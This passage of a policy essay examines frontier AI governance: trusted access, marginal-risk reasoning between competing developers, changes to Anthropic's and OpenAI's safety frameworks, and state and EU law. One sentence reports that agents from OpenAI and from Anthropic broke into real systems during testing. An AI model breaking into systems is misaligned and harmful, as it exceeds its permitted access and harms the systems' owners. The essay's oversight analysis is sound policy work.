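Another objection is that trusted access gives a few companies power over everyone else's security. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. An equally trustworthy competitor that Anthropic did not admit would have had a weaker tool. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also launch partners, and all three sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They run a large share of the world's software, which was a good reason to choose them, but Anthropic should still expect people to ask whether it would have chosen them without the business relationship.

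Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do this work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further and proposes that regulators run the tiers. Either change would answer most of the objection, because a seller with an interest in the outcome would no longer decide who gets access.

It would also give officials more say over who gets a powerful tool, and the events of June are a warning about that. Officials know things about hostile groups that no company does, so their advice on applicants is worth having, but they can also reward friends and punish critics. The executive order lets them help choose trusted partners without setting out how they should choose. By its terms it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a security firm that officials kept off the list could not use it to challenge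 them.

Leaving the choice to developers does not remove this danger, because a government that can switch off a product in an evening can influence its maker's decisions. A law could reduce the danger by requiring whoever runs the list to publish the criteria, give reasons for a refusal and hear appeals. The reasons would sometimes have to be vague, because attackers would learn from a detailed explanation how to pass the next time. An independent reviewer with access to the secret evidence could handle those cases, but the process would be slow.

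### A volunteer with one small library

Anthropic lets open-source maintainers apply for access, but a check designed for companies will suit some of them badly. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of code may have no employer to vouch for them and no security team, even if thousands of companies use the code.

An AI developer can share a model's findings with volunteer maintainers without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a free service that uses the company's strongest models to scan the code of projects that opt in. Because the volunteers never operate the model, Anthropic has much less to vet. It mainly needs to confirm that the person asking maintains the project.

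Volunteer maintainers may not have time to check every report. Stenberg received 45 reports about curl, and more than half of the first 34 turned out to describe no vulnerability. At two hours each, checking all 45 would take 90 hours, or 18 weeks for someone with five hours a week to spare. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything, which is reasonable for a project with paid staff but could give a volunteer far more than they can check.

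Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These are the project's own figures, and the flaws it found may have been easier to fix than Anthropic's. But the gap between 80% and Anthropic's 12% is wide enough to suggest that a volunteer maintainer would be better off with three checked reports than with forty-five unchecked ones.

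## Whether risk tiers hold when developers compete

Restricting a dangerous ability protects people only until someone else offers the same ability with fewer restrictions. Developers therefore consider what rivals sell as well as what their own models can do. Marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what other available systems already pose, can be close to zero even for a very dangerous model.

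A developer can use low marginal risk to justify a release, or weaker safeguards, that its risk tiers would otherwise rule out. The argument has three premises:

1. A rival already offers the dangerous ability without comparable safeguards, or soon will.
2. Holding back would therefore hardly reduce the total risk.
3. Holding back would also hand the lead to less careful companies.

If all three are true, a careful company does more good by going ahead than by stopping.

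### Where the argument is strong and where it fails

Delaying a release doesn't protect anyone from a rival's model that is already on sale. If the rival's model is still six months away, the delay gives defenders six months to prepare, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. A developer may not know which situation it is in. It can test a rival's public model, but it can't see unreleased models or most of the rival's monitoring. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell where its competitors stand.

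The claim that holding back a model achieves little assumes that people who want to misuse it would use a rival's instead. That is plausible if the rival's safeguards don't work, but much less so if both companies' safeguards fail only occasionally. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each year of getting past any one company's safeguards, and the chances are independent. A second model on the market raises the attacker's chance of getting past at least one company's safeguards from 10% to 19%, so the second release adds nearly as much risk as the first. It would add none only if the first model's safeguards were certain to fail.

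A rival's weak safeguards may be a reason for a company to relax a filter against misuse, but not to relax the monitoring of its own agents. One company's accidents do not make another company's agents any safer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in by its agents, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests.

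The premise that a company's lead is worth keeping requires the company to be more careful than its rivals, which every company can believe of itself. A company that weakens its safeguards to keep up also becomes more like its rivals. The best argument for leading is that a leader can change how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, after which those companies take more interest in the practice. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some of this influence without being ahead.

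OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August and still released Astra on 3 September, which suggests that a short delay need not be ruinous. The pause is weak evidence of how a year-long delay would affect a developer.

### Two companies that reason the same way

Even when each company estimates its own marginal risk correctly, several of them can together create a risk that none would have chosen. Suppose companies A and B sell equally capable models, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe depends on their safeguards:

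| | B has strong safeguards | B has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong safeguards | 1% | 5% |
| A has weak safeguards | 5% | 6% |

The first company to weaken its safeguards adds 4 percentage points to the risk of harm, because people who want to cause harm now have a model that will help them. The second adds only 1 point, because most of those people are already using the first company's model. Suppose each company will weaken its safeguards if it expects to add no more than 2 points.

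A and B each do whatever they are sure the other will do. The risk stays at 1% if both keep their mitigations strong and rises to 6% if both weaken them. A company that is unsure weakens its mitigations if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. The risk can therefore reach 6% merely because each company suspects the other, even though neither would weaken its mitigations if it were sure the other would not.

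Afterwards, each company can truthfully say that it added 1 point to the risk, given what the other did. These additions total 2 points, but the risk has risen by 5. Neither company counts the remaining 3 points, because each treated the other's decision as fixed.

Risk can also rise gradually. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the best model already on sale. Each developer can call its own increase small, but after the tenth release the attacker's chance is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

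A fixed baseline prevents a rival's release from bringing a model back below a risk threshold. OpenAI's thresholds for biology compare a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons suggests a comparison with the best models of 2023. These companies consider marginal risk later, when they decide which safeguards are enough.

### From a promise to a plan

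Anthropic's policy has made an exception for competition since 2023, and the exception has broadened. Williams and Freund trace this change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.

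Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept this exception in a footnote. If Anthropic used it, the company would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. The main text made a much firmer promise, which version 3 removed in February 2026:

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | Not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels | To carry out the company's own plans whatever rivals do, and to promote stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
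| Standard for future models | Fixed safety levels, though the higher ones were largely undefined | A strong argument that the risk is contained, with no fixed list of controls |
| If safeguards are not ready | Use equally strong stopgaps, or else withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training, depending on what is missing | Delay in some situations that depend on competitors |
| Reports | Summaries of tests and safeguards when a model is deployed | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering the overall risk and why the benefits justify it |

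Anthropic (2026) explained the change when it published version 3. The company thinks the old policy achieved some of its aims, since it pushed Anthropic to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. But the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. These uncertain results did little to persuade governments or other companies to act.

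The other problem was cost, because Anthropic could afford its existing protections but doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

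The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead.
- If every relevant competitor can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

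In the two-company example, the commitment to match careful competitors would keep the risk at 1%, provided each company could see what the other was doing. The commitment is harder to apply to a larger industry. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of producing convincing evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time. A single secretive competitor would release Anthropic from the commitment.

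The two commitments to delay also cover only models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so they would not apply to a model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not replace Anthropic's researchers. Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some of them are careless. For that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. In April it clarified that the policy leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

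The Risk Reports provide a check on the marginal-risk argument. Anthropic has to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic set up, as well as the chief executive, though neither the board nor the trust represents the public.

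### How critics and defenders read the change

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3, mainly because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Breaking such a promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A company that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.

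They became more positive on closer reading. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and the footnote had always made its promise to do so conditional. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The old thresholds similarly gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections.

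Other readers lost trust in Anthropic. Many had taken the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them. This criticism does not depend on whether version 3 is the better policy. If a company promises to stop and then withdraws the promise before it has to, people have good reason to trust its next promise less.

The defence based on honesty is sound but incomplete. An accurate statement of what a company will do is more useful to a regulator than a promise it won't keep, but an ambitious promise can change what the company does. Anthropic says its old policy spurred it to build better safeguards. Under the new policy, it tries to keep some of that pressure through a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but achievable. Anthropic sets these goals itself, grades its own progress, and does not treat the goals as binding.

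Outside review could make the grading more credible, but version 3 requires it only if a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. A revision in April let the Trust request a review at other times and gave it the power to approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, though it depends on the Trust's willingness to use these powers.

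### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

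OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's old footnote, which could take effect when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. The requirement to remain more protective also means that two companies following it could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay above the other. But it allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of harmful attempts and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still meet that requirement. Only the limit on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI judges what counts as a meaningful increase.

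Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. Its safety committee considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish any context that was decisive in its choice to deploy, but it has to announce an adjustment only when it changes the requirement itself.

OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise the framework. When it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version, and it does not appear to have published a replacement since. Whether the new version keeps the adjustment clause will matter more now that OpenAI has a model at the highest threshold.

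### What the law makes companies do

California, New York and the European Union have all based rules on these company frameworks. A law that makes a company follow its framework can achieve only as much as the company commits to in it, and most companies commit to little. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

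The companies' scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new ideas. Nearly all of them failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to state what model capability would make them pause development. The study graded written frameworks, so a company with good practices but a vague framework would score badly. It also predates version 3 of Anthropic's framework.

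The measures now in force or on offer differ mainly in who can check a company's work:

| Measure | What it asks of large developers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use | The state's emergency office receives the reports, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
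| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Set risk tiers and decide beforehand what risk is acceptable, report on each model before release, and in most cases allow outside evaluation | The European Commission's AI Office, which can impose fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
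| White House accord (September 2026) | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Auditors that the companies hire |

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer can lawfully remove a commitment to pause if it publishes the change and its reasons. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements, and that it addresses those requirements in a separate Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Each company's most ambitious promises may therefore be in the document that regulators are least able to enforce.

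A $1 million penalty would hardly deter a company that expects to earn $50 million by releasing a model a month early. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. The European code is also the only one of the four that lets a regulator question whether the company's limit on risk is reasonable. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still show that it complies with the Act.

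The American accord is entirely voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start about a month before they know the standards. An auditor also has a reason to be lenient with the company that pays it. Anthropic's policy on reviewers partly addresses this by ruling out organisations with a financial stake in the company and warning against those that depend entirely on review work.

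OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

Independent checks could catch companies that break their promises and also supply the evidence that Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors requires. If each of five competitors had an 80% chance of being able to prove its safety, and audits raised that to 98%, the chance that all five could prove it would rise from about a third to about 90%.

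### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic concludes in its policy that third parties will probably have to govern all the leading developers. Williams and Freund thought the company was doing too little to bring this about. In November, Amodei set out five elements for a federal law: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power over the pace of the most advanced development. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

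A shared waiting period addresses the fear of losing the lead. If A and B both have to wait 75 days, neither gains on the other, but a rival outside the law's reach gains on both. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of a foreign one that never waits, and each wait sets them back by its full length. Three waits of 75 days would erase that lead. Amodei therefore combines the plan with export controls and an effort to reach an agreement with China, and he opposes a general pause.

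David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control, often by keeping out competitors. This is a reasonable worry about audits and risk assessments. If they cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that makes $20 billion, but 40% from one that makes $50 million.

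A law can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Anthropic's policy says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers. A waiting period would also be a poor way to protect a market leader, because it would delay the companies with the strongest models first. Sacks's objection is more persuasive when applied to test design. Regulators may rely on Anthropic and its rivals for expertise, and a company can favour tests that its own models pass. Public test methods and evaluators who don't depend on the companies for money would help prevent this.

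Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals initially met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed its own starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, so the two companies at least agree that developers need common rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Their leaders have backed calls for a bill to address public fears about AI, but the White House could oppose it.

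### Models that anyone can download

These measures all act on developers, but a developer cannot take back a model that people have copied. Once a downloadable model matches a hosted model's dangerous ability, the claim that the ability is already available is permanently true. Downloadable models have not been far behind the best hosted ones, so a risk tier that restricts misuse of a hosted model may prevent harm for only a limited time.

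Safeguards on a hosted model can be valuable even if an equally capable model later becomes available to download. Suppose the hosted model would contribute to 4 serious attacks a year without safeguards and 0.4 with them. If the downloadable model appears after nine months, the safeguards will have prevented 2.7 attacks by then. Afterwards they will prevent far fewer, because most attackers can use the other model. The safeguards may still stop people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model.

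A law can regulate a downloadable model before its release, while the developer can still decide whether to publish the weights. SB 53 and the EU's rules do not exempt the most capable models simply because their weights are public. But a developer with no business or staff in a country has little to fear from that country's fines, and one such developer can make a model's weights available everywhere. To prevent this, countries would have to agree on limits for releasing weights before the model exists.

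Developers and governments can also use the delay before the ability is freely available to repair software and set up screening of DNA orders. A company that cites a downloadable rival to justify weaker filters should therefore have to show that these other defences are ready.
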